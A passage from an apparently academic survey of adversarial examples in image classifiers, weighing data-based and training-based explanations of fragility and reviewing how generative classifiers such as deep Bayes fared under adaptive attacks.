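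Their worked example has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 training examples. Example $i$ has the value 100 at input $i$ and zero everywhere else, and half the examples belong to each class. In the robust network, neuron $i$ has a weight of 0.02 on input $i$ and a bias of $-1$. Given example $i$, it outputs $0.02\times100-1=1$, and every other neuron is a full unit below the point where it would respond.

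Another network has weights of 0.01 and no biases. It gives the same scores with smaller weights, which training favours. But even a slight increase in input now activates the neurons that should stay at zero. If an attacker raises each of the 5,000 inputs of the opposite class by 0.04, the output of each of their neurons rises by only 0.0004, but the total rises by 2, which turns a score of 1 into $-1$. This perturbation has a length of 2.8, whereas the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

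More generally, if there are $m$ training examples with a sizable share in each class, a perturbation of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the trained network's answer on all of them. The perturbation is the same for every example, apart from its sign. It depends only on the training data, so it works on every two-layer network that this kind of training could produce from that data, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

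The theorem covers only the training examples and, for random inputs, only about $\sqrt d$ of them. In experiments with up to 1,000 input dimensions and about 32,000 examples, Vardi and colleagues found that a single short perturbation still changed the answer on at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 neurons were about as fragile as networks with 8,000. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them.

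*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to data from which a network can generalise. The inputs form $k$ clusters, each containing a single class, and the cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to one another. A network that fits on the order of $k$ training examples, up to a logarithmic factor, also classifies almost all new inputs correctly. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$, but the trained network fails at a length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$. When there are many clusters, the trained network is therefore much less robust than the data allow.

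This loss is not inevitable given the data. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate on almost all new inputs, and an attacker needs a perturbation on the order of $\sqrt d$ to defeat it. A shortage of neurons does not explain the loss either, because the theorem holds at every width. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a robust network has to be large, but here even a very large network ends up fragile.

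Yet the result is compatible with part of Ilyas and colleagues' account. The attacker perturbs inputs along the sum of one class's cluster centres minus the sum of the other's. This direction predicts the class of nearly every input, and a small perturbation can reverse it, so it is a non-robust feature by their definition. The same data also contain robust features that would classify the inputs equally well. The fragile pattern therefore exists in the data, but the theorem supports the view that training explains why a network relies on it. It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs, because the proof requires a two-layer network and a limited number of well-separated clusters.

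### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that training on data of this kind makes each neuron's weights roughly proportional to the average of one class's cluster centres. The network merges several distinct features of a class into one direction, an effect they called feature averaging.

For example, suppose there are four kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Each kind has its own measurement, which is 10 for members of that kind and 0 for everything else. A feature-averaging network adds up the animal measurements and subtracts the vehicle measurements, so a cat scores 10. An attacker can bring the score to zero by lowering every animal measurement and raising every vehicle measurement by 1.25, which is a perturbation of length 3.5. A network that keeps the kinds apart could have one neuron for each kind, which responds only when that kind's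 measurement is above 5. Making this network misclassify the cat as a vehicle takes a perturbation of length 7.1, which is half the distance from the cat to the nearest vehicle.

With 100 kinds in each class, the network that keeps the kinds separate still withstands changes of up to 7.1. The averaging network now fails at a change of 0.7, because the attacker can spread the change over 200 measurements and shift each by only 0.05. These small shifts add up much as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, but over the features of a class instead of over pixels.

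The proof requires the cluster centres to be exactly at right angles and the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. But averaging also appeared in a simulation with 10 clusters and 3,072 inputs, far fewer than that condition suggests.

Li, Pan and colleagues also proved that finer labels remove the problem in this setting. If each training example is labeled with its cluster, gradient descent learns a separate direction for each cluster, and classification into the original two classes is then about as robust as the data allow. The labels alone do not guarantee this, because another network fits them perfectly and is still fragile. The result also depends on gradient descent, which finds a robust network with cluster labels but a fragile one with only the two class labels.

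To test the idea on photographs, they merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two groups and another on the original ten classes, then combined the second network's scores to choose between the two groups. The network trained on ten classes had higher robust accuracy than the other as the perturbations grew. The same was true for telling odd MNIST digits from even ones.

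Both networks were trained on the same images, with the same fragile patterns, so the difference between them favours training as the explanation. It also fits Nguyen and colleagues' view that a network learns only as much about an object as its labels require, and their finding that dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides into many classes, were the hardest to fake. But finer labels alone can't remove the weakness, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network already learns from ten classes and is still fragile.

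### Features that share units

A feature-averaging network may have room to keep its features apart and still not do so. The superposition account starts instead from a shortage of room, which makes the directions of the features overlap. If feature $j$ has direction $v_j$, of length 1, and strength $a_j$, then reading it off from the layer's activity $h$ gives

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

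The sum is interference from the other features, and an attacker can increase it by activating many of them slightly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as their features began to overlap. The researchers hesitated to say how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis later found that vulnerability also depends on how the features are arranged. When their small networks stored features in opposite pairs, vulnerability dropped for a while even though overlap had increased.

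Gorton and Lewis also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to separate overlapping features, to count the active features in ResNet-18. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. The superposition account predicts such an increase, but attacked images might activate more features simply because they are unusual. Images from the one-step attack activated only 128.

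Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a more exact test. In their artificial task, each input counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after any perturbation, and tell an adversarial example from an input whose class had really changed. The network had to represent $k$ classes with fewer than $k$ hidden units. If $W$ contains the first-layer weights, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the output weights for the original class and the target class, the best perturbation of a given length is

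$$\delta\propto W^\top(w_b-w_a)$$

The perturbations from gradient attacks pointed in almost exactly this direction. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the network had one unit per class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget.

The data determined how well attacks transferred. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Superposition therefore can't be attributed to training alone, because although a lack of units forces features to overlap, patterns in the data can determine which ones do.

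Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used only the output weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. They also trained networks without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This cut the number of directions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

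Feature overlap shapes attacks when the layer is narrow, but it may not determine whether they succeed. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that adversarial robustness in these experiments stayed low and roughly flat as the narrow layer changed. If overlap near the output were the main cause, reducing it should have made the networks more robust. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and leave open whether a network can be vulnerable without it.

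In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with fragile features by training small networks to reproduce 100 features, 30 strong and 70 faint, from only 20 units. Under adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity. Under ordinary training, they dropped none at two of those levels. These results suggest that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features, which leaves fewer to represent.

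But the experiment's design made this outcome very likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones. The attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, or about 1. A faint feature never exceeded 0.2, so the attacker could easily outweigh it. The task also had no class labels, so these features could not be useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

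In 2019, a discussion of Ilyas and colleagues' work in the journal *Distill* tested the two positions more directly. Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence was that a network can learn the true classes from relabelled adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether this result depends on how the attacker makes the examples. For instance, an ordinary attack that moves a picture of a dog towards "plane" might make it bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The altered picture would then contain a real pattern that another network could learn.

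To avoid adding such patterns, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18 networks and used them to correct each step of the attack:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t-\alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f,x_t,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i[\nabla_x L(f_i,x_t,y)]\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, the $f_i$ are the ten others, and $y$ is the true label. The step moves $f$ towards the wrong class and the other networks towards the right one. Nakkiran then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' next-class experiment with both kinds of attack.

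| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Also fools a new network | Network trained on the examples: gives true label | Gives next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Corrected, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_2$ norm | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Corrected, $\ell_2$ norm | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The corrected attack was almost as successful against its own target, but its examples rarely transferred. A network trained on them learned to recognise the visible objects and gave them the shifted labels, but it learned almost nothing about the true classes.

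Small changes to ordinary photographs can therefore cause errors that do not depend on patterns in the data, which is evidence against explaining the weakness by the data alone. But Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary attacks at the usual budget very rarely produce such errors. Fragile patterns seem to be the easiest weakness to exploit, with others available to attackers who look for them. Removing the patterns might therefore make a network less fragile but not robust.

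Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such errors exist and that they had never meant to rule them out. They also pointed out that models failed to learn from the same examples that failed to transfer. This is expected if shared patterns cause transfer, so the experiment supports their explanation of transfer but limits their explanation of vulnerability.

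Nakkiran's second experiment used a dataset with no fragile patterns, at least if fragility is defined by the data alone. Every image is a black or white square with slight random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from $-1$ for black to $+1$ for white, a linear classifier can tell the squares apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

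The network was robust after one pass through the training set but became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels, because it then had to give different answers to nearly identical images. The fragility required both pixel noise and label noise. Training clearly created a weakness here that the true classes do not require, though wrong labels are themselves a fault in the data. Engstrom and colleagues noted that ordinary networks stay robust on the squares without label noise or overfitting. It is unclear how much of the fragility of photograph classifiers comes from memorising bad labels.

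Ordinary training on Ilyas and colleagues' "robust" training set produced a partly robust network. Engstrom and colleagues argued, in the strongest point of their reply, that this disproves any claim that standard training makes a network fragile regardless of the data. That is correct, but it doesn't contradict the theorem from Frei and colleagues, which covers only one kind of data. Crawford and colleagues also found very little of this robustness at the usual perturbation size for CIFAR-10.

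### Which patterns a network picks up

If training partly decides which patterns a network uses, two networks trained on the same images should sometimes rely on different fragile patterns. Springer and colleagues found signs of this. They used Ilyas and colleagues' method to rebuild CIFAR-10 test images from one network's features, then showed the images to a separately trained ordinary ResNet-50. It classified 58.3% of them correctly when the source was another ordinary network, but 79.9% when the source had received very slight adversarial training. When the source had received stronger adversarial training, the figure fell to 56.3%.

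Attacks built on slightly robust networks also transferred better to other networks, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. To explain this, Springer and colleagues propose that fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful things, which entangles them with robust features. Many such details, like the texture of a dog's nose, predict the class equally well, so different networks can learn different ones.

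Their evidence for this was weak on CIFAR-10 but stronger on nine groups of ImageNet classes. Networks trained on relabelled images, with every label shifted, scored 22 to 24% on images rebuilt from robust features. The researchers took chance to be 11.1%, but a network could beat that just by predicting "dog" more often if dogs are as overrepresented as in Ilyas and colleagues' similar collection. Entanglement would make each side partly right, since the data would supply the details and training would select among them. It also makes fragile patterns more like Nguyen and colleagues' discriminative features, since the nose is a real part of the dog and is enough to identify it.

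*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* finds that fragile patterns are of little use to networks that learn without labels. This also suggests that training plays a role, because the patterns' usefulness depends on what the network is learning to do. But a network trained without labels has little reason to keep a pattern that only helps predict labels, so the patterns can still be real evidence of the class.

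### Changing one part at a time

Li, Fan and colleagues, in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, compared several explanations in controlled experiments on small image collections.

| Change | Effect under attack |
|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay, to weaken the linear response | Lower confidence, no clear effect on accuracy |
| Class probabilities that need not add up to one | Lower confidence; higher accuracy under weak attacks, lower under strong ones |
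| A new final layer that removes both the linear weights and the constraint on the probabilities | Lower confidence and higher accuracy under strong attacks |
| Training without the hardest images | Higher accuracy |
| Fewer classes to tell apart | Higher accuracy |

Removing the requirement that class probabilities add up to one lowered confidence in wrong answers but did not reliably prevent them. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' discriminative view as an explanation of high confidence, which matters most for fooling images. It gives the view much less support as an explanation of why small changes cause errors.

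Li, Fan and colleagues trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and picked out the hardest images, those that all ten always misclassified. They then trained one network without these images and, as a control, another without the same number of randomly chosen images. Leaving out the hard images made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. This fits Nakkiran's example with squares, in which a network became fragile by fitting examples that contradicted the rest. The result gives some support, on real photographs, to the view that the weakness lies in the training, although the improvement came from changing the data.

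The benefit of having fewer classes need not contradict feature averaging, in which finer labels help, because the two experiments changed different things. Li, Pan and colleagues kept the two-way task fixed and gave the network more detail about each class, whereas Li, Fan and colleagues made the task itself harder by going from two digits to all ten. The second study also relied mainly on the one-step attack. A new final layer can defeat such an attack by masking the gradient, without making the network more robust, so the results for the altered final layers are the least certain.

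### An experiment to separate the views

Adversarial training can't show whether the weakness lies in the data or in the training, because it changes both the training images and what the network learns from them. A better test would use artificial images with correct labels and patterns that the experimenter controls. Each class would contain several kinds of object, with large, robust parts that are enough for perfect accuracy. The experimenter would vary whether the images also contain a separate faint pattern that predicts the class, how many kinds of object each class contains, and how many units the network has.

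If faint, fragile patterns in the data are the cause, networks should be fragile when those patterns are present and robust when they are absent. If feature averaging is the cause, networks of any width should be fragile with or without those patterns, and more fragile when a class contains more kinds of example. Training with a separate label for each kind should then make them robust. If superposition is the cause, fragility should fade once the network is wide enough to give each feature its own direction.

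The evidence so far is mixed on whether a network's width affects its vulnerability. Vardi and colleagues saw almost no difference between networks with 100 and 8,000 neurons, but in an artificial task from Stevinson and colleagues, adversarial examples disappeared once each class had its own unit. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), a study of language models, raises the related question of whether forcing features closer to right angles would make a network harder to attack. To answer it for photographs, researchers would have to compare networks with the same accuracy on clean images and use adaptive attacks, in case the method that separates the features also masks the gradient.

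## Why a generative classifier might resist attack, and why it might not

Most of the networks described so far were discriminative classifiers, so their failures cannot show whether modelling the inputs would have helped. There are two separate arguments that it would, one based on how probable the input is, $p(x)$, and the other on how well the input fits each class, $p(x|y)$.

### Discounting confidence in improbable inputs

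A generative classifier models inputs and labels together, so it gives $p(x)$ as well as the label probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that fooling images should have a very low $p(x)$, so one could discount the classifier's confidence in them. They couldn't test this in 2014 because the generative models of the time did not scale to data like ImageNet.

Bayes' rule alone does not apply this discount. In the earlier example, a perfect discriminative classifier labelled a patch of static "starfish" with 99% confidence. A perfect generative classifier would do the same, because its answer depends on the same ratio of likelihoods. But it also computes the likelihoods themselves, and *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) points out that these can reveal an input that fits neither class.

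To make use of them, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, reject any input whose $-\log p(x)$ is too far above the average for the training data. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, instead add a constant $\eta$ to the score of every class:

$$p(y|x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\big(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\big)}$$

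Here $\ell_y(x)$ is an estimate of $\log p(x|y)$ and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Suppose there are ten classes and $\eta=1$. If the exponential is 80 for one class and almost zero for the others, the confidence is 81/90, or 90%. For a patch of static, the exponential might be 0.01 for one class and 0.00001 for the others. The confidence would then be 99% without the constant $\eta$, but with it the confidence is 10%, which is chance.

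This argument applies to fooling images, which can be very far from any photograph. It applies to small perturbations only if natural images occupy a region so thin that a slight change moves a picture out of it. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma call this assumption the "off-manifold" conjecture. Even then, a classifier that detects an attack on a picture of a cat and rejects the picture still hasn't recognised the cat.

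Some defences used a model of natural images to make an input more like a natural image, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues objected that many adversarial examples already look like normal images, and that the classifier is still as vulnerable as before. They proposed modelling each class separately and using those models to choose the label.

### Comparing the classes on the whole input

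If the label depends on $p(x|y)$, an image should count as a bus only if it contains the features of a bus. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* how training encourages this. Unlike a discriminative classifier, a model of $p(x|y)$ that has found a shortcut can still reduce its loss substantially by predicting the rest of the image, so it has to learn the object as well. They studied changes in the source of the data, not attacks. In one of their text experiments, training on $p(x|y)$ helped but adding $p(x)$ to ordinary training did not, which is a reason to consider the arguments for modelling $p(x|y)$ and $p(x)$ separately.

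The model from Schott and colleagues shows how this could stop small perturbations. Each class has a generator $G_c$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. Apart from a term for how likely $z$ is, the log-likelihood of class $c$ is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\min_z\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2$$

plus a constant. The classifier therefore chooses the class whose generator can come closest to the input. Let the closest image from the right class be at distance $d_y$, and the closest from a wrong class at distance $d_c$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can increase $d_y$ by at most $\epsilon$ and reduce $d_c$ by at most $\epsilon$, so the wrong class can't win unless

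$$\epsilon\ge\frac{d_c-d_y}{2}$$

For example, if the distances are 2 and 8, no perturbation shorter than 3 can change the answer. This classifier is close to the robust one in Yang and colleagues' proof, but it uses a generator instead of a list of every possible member of the class.

However, the guarantee depends on the single number $\sigma$, which makes errors of the same size equally improbable in every direction. Schott and colleagues built this property into the model, and a generative model that learned how images vary might not have it.

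### A generative classifier can be linear

Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes follow bell curves with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the inputs vary together. Up to a shared constant, the log-likelihoods are

$$\log p(x|\pm)=-\tfrac12(x-\mu_\pm)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_\pm)$$

Both contain the term $-\tfrac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

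$$\log\frac{p(x|+)}{p(x|-)}=w^\top x+b,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

where $b$ does not depend on $x$. The result is a single weighted sum, like the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked. Many small changes can add up in the same way here, and it makes no difference that the weights came from a model of the inputs.

The cancelled term makes inputs far from both classes improbable. Without it, the classifier's confidence keeps rising as an input moves away from the data along $w$. The classifier therefore needs a separate check on $p(x)$ to resist even fooling images.

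If the inputs vary equally in every direction, $w$ points along the line between the two means, which gives Tanay and Griffin's natural boundary. Otherwise, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts the boundary by giving extra weight to directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attack does the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction.

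Their own example with one robust and one fragile measurement already used a generative classifier. It relied heavily on the fragile measurement because that measurement varied so little within each class. With enough data, such a classifier learns both classes exactly, and its vulnerability is then "governed entirely by the true data distribution".

Li, Kumar and Pathak see generative classifiers' preference for consistent features as an advantage, because these classifiers give less weight to a shortcut that sometimes fails. But a fragile pattern can be very consistent on ordinary inputs, so the same preference could also leave a classifier vulnerable to attack.

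Bayes' rule is also designed for accuracy on unaltered inputs. It labels each input using only the likelihoods at that point, whereas a robust classifier has to consider which other inputs an attacker could move there. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the most robust classifiers for classes that follow bell curves and found a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. The trade-off grows when some classes are much more common than others.

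If the two covariance matrices differ, the squared terms don't cancel and the boundary can curve. Deep generative models can represent far more complicated classes. The derivation therefore supports Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that being generative is not enough to make a classifier robust, but it doesn't imply that every generative classifier is vulnerable.

### When the attacked input looks typical

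A stronger objection applies even to a perfect generative model with no restriction on its form. Take a $+1$ input in the artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, with its 10,000 weak features and one feature that is right 95% of the time. If an attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.06, or twice its mean, then

$$\mathcal{N}(0.03,1)-0.06=\mathcal{N}(-0.03,1)$$

The weak features now have exactly the distribution of a genuine $-1$ input, so no test on these features can detect the attack, whether it uses $p(x)$, $p(x|y)$ or anything else.

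Only the reliable feature still favours the true class. The exact log-likelihood ratio has one part for each kind of evidence:

$$\log\frac{p(x|+)}{p(x|-)}=\pm\ln 19+0.06\sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001}x_i$$

The reliable feature contributes about 2.9 in one direction or the other. For an ordinary $+1$ input, the weak features contribute 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. After the attack, they contribute $-18$ on average, which outweighs the 2.9. A classifier with perfect knowledge of both classes gets about 99.95% of ordinary inputs right, but only about 0.6% of attacked ones.

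The overall $p(x)$ is little help in detecting attacks either. A conflict between the reliable feature and the weak ones makes an input 19 times less probable, which lowers $\log p(x)$ by 2.9. But random variation in the weak features gives $\log p(x)$ a standard deviation of about 71. A detector that looks for this conflict would catch about 95% of attacked inputs, but would also reject about 5% of ordinary ones.

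The attacker does have to choose the size of the change carefully. If they lowered every weak feature by 0.12, the average of those features would be about six standard deviations from its normal value for class $-1$, and a likelihood test could easily detect the change. An attack that only tries to cause a confident error may overshoot in this way, so stopping it is weak evidence that a defense would stop a more careful attacker.

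The theorem from Fawzi and colleagues leads to a similar problem for images. They distinguish changes that keep a picture within the distribution of natural images from arbitrary changes to its pixels. They assume that a smooth generator produces the images, and the small changes in their theorem turn one picture into another that the generator could also produce. A test that rejects only pictures outside the generator's range would therefore accept the altered pictures.

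In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the vulnerability comes from the classes themselves. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) showed that a tiny error in the model can also cause it. In the paper's example, nearly all members of class 0 lie in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and nearly all members of class 1 lie much farther out. Both classes have a few members inside the ball, but class 0 has far more. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly, but it spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

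In high dimensions this error is almost too small to measure, because nearly all the volume is in the shell. With 1,000 dimensions and a shell of thickness 0.1, the ball contains about $4\times10^{-42}$ of the total. If class 0 really has one member in a million inside the ball and class 1 has one in a billion, an input there is a thousand times more likely to belong to class 0, but the model is almost certain that it belongs to class 1. An attacker can cause a confident error by moving nearly any member of class 0 inwards by at most 0.1, and the likelihood rises instead of falling.

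This rules out a general guarantee that an almost perfect generative model will be robust or at least detect attacks. The example does not show that models of photographs make this kind of error, because it relies on a region that contains almost no real data.

### What the likelihood measures

For photographs, the likelihood may also depend mostly on things that have little to do with the object. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an input into a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$. If the two are independent,

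$$\log p(x)=\log p(x_B)+\log p(x_S)$$

Suppose a model needs 10,000 bits to encode the background of a typical photograph and 700 bits to encode the object. A more predictable background that needs 10% fewer bits reduces the total by 1,000 bits, which is more than the entire object needs. A strange object against a plain background could then have a higher likelihood than a normal photograph. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) found that pictures with duller backgrounds tended to score higher in one image model.

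Ren and colleagues propose training a second model on randomly altered inputs, so that it learns mainly the background, and subtracting its log-likelihood from that of the first. If both models describe the background equally well, the difference reflects only the meaningful part of the input. The problem was still open when Kim proposed another remedy in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

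An input can also have a high likelihood without being typical. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions and variance 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away because the region near the centre has so little volume. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) use a similar argument to explain why a model can give high likelihoods to images it would never generate. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suggest also rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high.

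The argument from $p(x|y)$ has a related weakness. A generative model has to account for the whole image, and the label is a very small part of that. Generative training therefore gives nearly all the weight to what the classes have in common, which discriminative training neglects. Fetaya and colleagues point out that knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits. Their CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits per colour value, or some 10,700 bits per image, so a model that made no use of the label would need at most about 0.03% more.

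A wrong label doesn't necessarily make an input look improbable. With ten classes, a classifier is 99.999% confident in the right class if that class's log-likelihood is only about 20 bits higher than each of the others. If likelihoods vary by much more than that from one photograph to the next, a picture of a cat labeled "dog" will still have an ordinary value of $p(x|y)$.

An attacker can also target the likelihood directly. Fetaya and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that adds a penalty to the attacker's loss:

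$$\max\{0,\,-\log p(x')-T\}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $T$ is the detection threshold. The penalty is zero once the image passes the test, so the attacker looks for a change that causes an error and avoids detection. If the background dominates the likelihood, the attacker might offset a suspicious change to the object by making a patch of sky slightly smoother. A robust generative classifier must therefore assign low likelihoods to unnatural inputs, even when an attacker has optimised them. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) considered this beyond the density models of the time.

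### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation of the weakness | Prediction for generative classifiers |
|---|---|
| Classifiers learn only what separates classes | They should resist attack better as they model more of each object, and successful attacks should make the image look like the new class |
| The data contain useful but fragile patterns | They should be vulnerable if they learn these patterns, so a more accurate model may be easier to attack |
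| Networks respond too linearly | They should be vulnerable if their log-likelihood ratios are nearly linear |
| High-dimensional geometry brings errors close to every input | They should face the same limits as other classifiers |
| Training merges the features of a class | They should be more robust if they represent the different kinds within a class separately |
| Features share too few units | They should be vulnerable if their own internal features overlap |

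The prediction about merged features depends on how the generative model describes a class. In the earlier example with four kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, a model with one bell curve per class and a shared covariance matrix learns the same fragile weighted sum as the feature-averaging network. A model with a separate bell curve for each of the eight kinds, all equally wide, would withstand perturbations about twice as large.

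The clearest disagreement is over whether better generative models will make classifiers more robust. They should if classifiers are fragile because they learn too little about each class. But if the cause is that classifiers learn real but delicate patterns, a better generative model may learn more of those patterns. Photographs are a better test of this than handwritten digits, because rounding the pixels in a digit image can remove a small perturbation.

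## How generative classifiers have fared under attack

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine to test whether generative training protects a model. The model's layers influence one another in both directions, and it learns to fill in any missing part of an image and its label from the rest. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits, but under an attack with a budget of 0.25 its error rose to 97.5%, higher than the 89.4% of their discriminative maxout network.

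They chose this model because it classified digits itself and they could compute its gradients. Other generative models either needed a separate discriminative classifier to label digits accurately, which an attacker could target instead, or classified digits through steps with no usable gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model robust, though they allowed that some other form of generative training might help. They reported only the error rate, so it is unclear whether the attacked digits would have had a suspiciously low $p(x)$.

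### Deep Bayes and its re-evaluation

The deep Bayes classifier from Li, Bradshaw and Sharma looked much more robust at first. It uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. To classify an image $x$, the classifier tries each label $y$ in turn. It draws $K$ codes $z_k$ that the encoder considers plausible for that image and label, and computes

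$$\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x,z_k,y)}{q(z_k|x,y)}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the encoder gave each code. The result estimates $\log p(x,y)$, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used 10 codes per label.

They built four generative versions, which differ in how the image, the label and the code depend on one another. The versions they tried on all ten CIFAR-10 classes were less than 50% accurate on clean images, so they tested only on airplanes and frogs, using 1,577 images that every model classified correctly. At a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one, the best version still classified 65.63% correctly under projected gradient descent and 37.60% under a variant that adds momentum. The other three scored between 14% and 26%. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, none of the four classified more than 8% correctly under the stronger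 of the two attacks. The discriminative versions generally did worse on both datasets.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also checked for gradient masking by running attacks that did not use the classifier's own gradients, all of which were weaker than the gradient attack. On MNIST, an attack that estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs left the best version with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 29.7% for projected gradient descent. They inferred that the true gradients were informative and that masking was unlikely. But the comparison shows only that the gradient attack was stronger than the others they tried, and all of them could have been weak.

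*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including deep Bayes, and designed new attacks for each. It found the original deep Bayes results suspect because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any MNIST digit into a uniform grey square, yet the original attacks had not reduced accuracy to zero.

The team first tried random perturbations, and after a few thousand tries per digit, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. The cause was the classifier's randomness. With only 10 codes, its scores varied so much that it misclassified an unaltered digit 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same digit until the classifier made a mistake.

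They then looked at the score itself. In the released code for the best version, each draw's score has four parts:

$$-\|x-x^*\|_2^2-L_{\text{label}}+\log p(z)-\log q(z)$$

Here $x^*$ is the rebuilt image, and $L_{\text{label}}$ measures how badly a second decoder predicts the label from the code. The team found that only $L_{\text{label}}$ varied much between labels. They attacked that term alone, averaging over 100 codes to reduce the randomness. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, and CIFAR-10, at 8/255.

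Deep Bayes was a poor test of the idea that comparing whole images with each class makes a classifier robust. Its answer depended mainly on predicting a label from a code, as a discriminative classifier does, and hardly at all on how well it could rebuild the image under each label.

The CIFAR-10 version had a further weakness because Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had trained it on the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary image classifier, to reach about 90% accuracy on all ten classes. The attackers altered each picture until its VGG16 features matched those of a picture from another class, which fooled both the classifier and its detector every time. On MNIST, each adversarial example had a 90% chance of fooling both, and the attack always worked once the attackers fixed the random draws. The original adaptive attack had evaded the detector but fooled the classifier less often as a result.

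### Searching for the closest digit

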